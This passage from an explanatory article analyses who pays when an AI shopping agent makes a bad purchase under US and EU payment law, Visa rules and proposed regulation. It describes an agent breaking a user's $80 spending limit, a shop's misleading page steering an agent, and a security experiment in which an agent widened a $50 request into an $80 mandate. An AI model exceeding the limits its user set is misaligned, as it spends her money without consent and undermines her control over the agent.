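US courts have applied this to people who exceed their permission. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot its fuel card but restricted which flights he could use it for. He ignored the restrictions, and the company still had to pay because handing him the card gave him apparent authority. The court treated cards obtained through theft, loss or fraud differently. If courts treat an agent provider like that pilot, Ana would pay for the purchase that broke the limit, and the bank would cover all but $50 of the charges made with the stolen key.

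If Ana paid by credit card after a misleading page, she can raise her complaint against Northside with the card issuer and withhold what she still owes for the purchase. The purchase must have cost more than $50, she must first have tried to settle with the shop, and the sale must have taken place in her state or within 100 miles of her home. Her $95 order from a local grocer should qualify. Regulation E has no equivalent rule for debit cards.

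### The European payment rules

Under the EU's current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If Ana denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. Even then, a record that someone used her card or key does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. She has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day.

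This makes the case of the stolen key easier for Ana than in the United States. A payer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss after a theft, but not if she couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment, and Ana could hardly notice someone copying a key from her agent provider's server. She also pays nothing if the bank did not require strong customer authentication, unless she committed fraud. An unattended agent can't supply her fingerprint, so a bank that lets it pay without one accepts much of this risk.

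The broken limit is harder to settle. If Ana consented only to orders of up to $80, a $95 order looks unauthorised. The bank could answer that she had agreed to let the agent's signature count as her consent and had never mentioned a limit. She might be helped by another rule, which lets a payer reclaim a card payment within eight weeks if her authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. The rule suits hotel and car-hire bills. Ana's open mandate states no exact amount, but the agent's closed mandate does, and it is unclear which would count as her authorisation.

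A new EU Payment Services Regulation will replace much of this. Negotiators agreed on it in November 2025, and the final text appeared in April 2026, according to William Fry's *PSD3 PSR final compromise texts are published*. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May, but formal adoption was still to follow, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so it can't apply to Ana's anchovy purchase before 2028. It adds a refund for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but that refund doesn't cover cases where a grocer deceives an agent.

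Britain kept the earlier EU rules in similar form. In July 2026 the Treasury asked whether the parts on consent, security checks and liability should change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for shops.

### Chargebacks and Visa's new rules

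When an agent gets a small purchase wrong, most shoppers will ask the card issuer for a chargeback rather than argue about Regulation E. A chargeback takes the money back from the shop under the card network's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that people will use returns and chargebacks when an agent books the wrong hotel or buys the wrong bag.

A card issuer has to assign each chargeback to a category, and only the stolen key fits one easily, as fraud. "Not as described" is a poor fit for the misreading, because the tins that arrived matched their description. It is also a poor fit for the misleading page, because Northside described the case of forty accurately and lied about the single tins. When the agent broke the $80 limit, Northside charged the price the agent had accepted. According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, neither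 Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute category for agents or a place in the dispute file for a mandate's contents.

Visa released a new framework for agent purchases in April 2026. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) describes it as a way to automate buying and selling on criteria set in advance. The edition of Visa's rules dated 24 October puts duties on agent providers, and Visa can disqualify a provider. According to Chargeflow, a provider must verify the cardholder's identity, get her consent, give her instructions an expiry date, buy only according to criteria she has set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

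But section 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by the agent provider. Read literally, that includes actions the other sections forbid, so if the provider's software exceeds Ana's $80 limit, the provider has broken Visa's rules but Ana is responsible for the result. Chargeflow advises shops to cite the section when a cardholder blames her agent. The section has limited force against Ana, because Visa's rules bind banks and other companies in its network and can't take away her statutory protection against unauthorised payments. The rules matter most where the statutes already leave the loss with her. Mastercard's published principles for agent purchases require clear intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but don't cover liability.

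An existing Visa programme, Compelling Evidence 3.0, could also help a shop rebut a genuine fraud claim after a theft. Visa designed it to catch customers who falsely deny their own orders, and it lets a shop contest a claim by showing that the cardholder took part in the purchase. The evidence includes details that match earlier, undisputed purchases, such as the internet address or the customer's account. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, many customers' orders may come from the same addresses, so a thief using the same provider could place orders that appear to match Ana's earlier purchases.

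Shops sometimes refund orders they could defend, because they pay for handling disputes and Visa monitors shops that have too many. Northside may decide that taking back forty tins is cheaper than arguing.

### Who probably bears the loss

The table assumes that Ana paid by card, that the tins are unopened if she received them, and that nobody gives a voluntary refund.

| What went wrong | United States | European Union | Unsettled |
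|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Ana | Ana pays the return postage if she withdraws within 14 days, otherwise the full price | Whether an agent can acknowledge the duty to pay in the EU |
| Misleading page | Northside, if Ana can prove the lie, otherwise Ana | Northside, if Ana can prove the lie, otherwise as for a misreading | Whether deceiving software counts as deceiving its user |
| Stolen key | The card issuer or Northside, apart from $50 or more that Ana may have to bear | The bank or Northside, and usually nothing for Ana | Whether the agent provider must reimburse them |
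| Broken limit | Probably Ana | The bank, if the limit was part of her consent, otherwise as for a misreading | Whether a limit counts if only the agent provider knew of it |

The card network's rules determine whether the card issuer or Northside bears the loss from a stolen key. For online fraud, the shop usually bears it unless the issuer authenticated the buyer.

### A signed mandate as evidence

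A mandate can help either side in these disputes. If the agent exceeded Ana's spending limit, the mandate would be her best evidence, because it would show that she signed for $80 and the agent signed for $95. If the agent misread her request, the mandate could lose her the case. The agent might have written "forty tins" in the mandate and Ana might have approved it with a glance at her phone, in which case Northside could show that she signed for forty. If a misleading page led to the purchase, the mandate doesn't settle much, because it contains the basket but not the false claim that led the agent to choose it.

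The larger worry is that banks and shops will treat a valid signature as settling any dispute. According to its documentation, AP2 provides proof of intent that the user can't later deny, and Chargeflow recommends using consent records to answer customers who claim they didn't authorise an order. Some banks in Britain made a similar argument when they refused to refund customers because bank records showed that someone had entered the correct PIN. In 2010, researchers at Cambridge showed that a thief could pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN, and the shop's terminal would still record that the correct PIN had been entered.

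Under consumer law, the burden of proof in the United States and the rule on recorded use in Europe limit what a bank can prove with such a record. But few people will pursue a $95 dispute far enough to benefit. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* makes the related point that signed mandates and network rules, which are private choices, will determine how companies handle disputes long before a court or legislature decides the legal questions.

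Shops can fairly reply that some customers falsely deny placing orders, and that an honest grocer without good records loses both the goods and the money. A signed record protects that grocer, and it would also help Ana if an agent provider claimed she had never set a limit. Subscription Insider expects proof of permission to become about as important as payment processing once agents make recurring purchases.

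A mandate's weight as evidence depends on who signed it. A signature from the key on Ana's phone is good evidence that she approved what was on the screen, though not that she noticed every number. A bank shouldn't count the agent provider's signature against her without the provider's logs. Ana should receive a copy of the mandate to keep. Visa's 120-day period for order confirmations covers less than a third of the 13 months in which a European customer can report an unauthorised payment.

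For now, many disputes will have no signed record. Chargeflow cites a finding by the security firm Arkose Labs that only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 carried a verified Web Bot Auth signature. These signatures identify the agent and don't record the customer's consent, but a shop that can't identify the agent is unlikely to hold the customer's mandate.

### Making the agent provider pay

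If neither the shop nor the bank has to pay, Ana can only turn to the agent provider. Goodwin sees the real risk in disputes between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf. Terms of service for consumer software often disclaim responsibility for mistakes and cap damages. According to TinyFish, Visa's rules also require the cardholder to acknowledge responsibility, so Ana may accept responsibility on one of the screens she taps through when adding her card.

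European law can strike out such terms in consumer contracts if they are unfair, and it requires digital services to work as the supplier promised. An agent that lets through a $95 order despite an $80 spending limit fails that test fairly clearly, but one that misreads an ambiguous request may not. The EU's new product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for $95 spent on unwanted food.

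Regulators have mostly said that existing law is enough for now. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, listed liability as one of the open problems that same month. In November, Chargeflow, which reports both remarks, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

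British regulators have been more specific about businesses that use agents to deal with customers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains the Competition and Markets Authority's March guidance that consumer law applies to what a business's AI agent does just as it applies to what its staff do. Cooley (2026) adds that the business that deploys the agent is responsible, not the company that trained the model. Northside therefore couldn't blame the developer if its sales agent lied to Ana's agent. On 30 October the authority and three other regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to agents that work for consumers.

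The European Commission has gone furthest, with a proposal on 11 November for a Digital Fairness Act. Under Article 26, anyone who offers consumers an agent that makes contracts would have to let them choose a setting at first use: the agent asks about every purchase, only about those that meet the consumer's criteria, or never. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the provider would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form and let the consumer change it at any time. According to Chargeflow, a provider that earns a fee from a proposed purchase or has another conflict of interest would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation whatever the setting.

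Under the proposal, consumers would keep all their rights when they use an agent. But Article 26, as Chargeflow describes it, doesn't divide the loss from a bad purchase among consumer, provider and shop, and it leaves the validity of contracts to national law. A consumer's saved choice of "never ask" could even become evidence against them. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

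Other proposals come closer to deciding who pays. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB in March to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. If banks had to correct an agent's errors, they would probably use contracts to make its provider reimburse them. Busch suggests that providers should owe consumers a form of loyalty built into the agent's design, and that agents should pause for human confirmation above a certain value or for certain products. He also wants lawmakers to clarify how losses are divided among consumer, provider and trader.

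There is a good case for making the provider pay for many of these losses. The provider chooses the model, and some models follow a shop's false claims far more often than others. It can also test for misreadings across millions of orders, keep logs and buy insurance, while Ana can do little except stop using the agent. Having to pay for mistakes like the forty tins would give the provider a reason to make its agent check unusual quantities before buying.

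Providers can object that they would also have to pay when users give vague instructions or change their minds. They might protect themselves by asking for approval so often that the agent would hardly be worth using. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November, already requires biometric approval for every payment, and spending limits and advance approval are planned for later. Someone who runs free software on a home computer may have no provider to claim from.

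A workable division of liability would make the provider pay when its agent exceeds a stated limit, uses a key the provider failed to protect, or buys something plainly different from what the user asked for. The shop would pay for its own false statements, and the user would bear the cost of an ambiguous request, minus any refund for returning the item. The purchase has to be compared with Ana's original request, not only with the mandate. Otherwise a provider could reduce its liability by having its agent write wider limits into the mandate. In one security experiment, an agent turned a $50 request into an $80 mandate.
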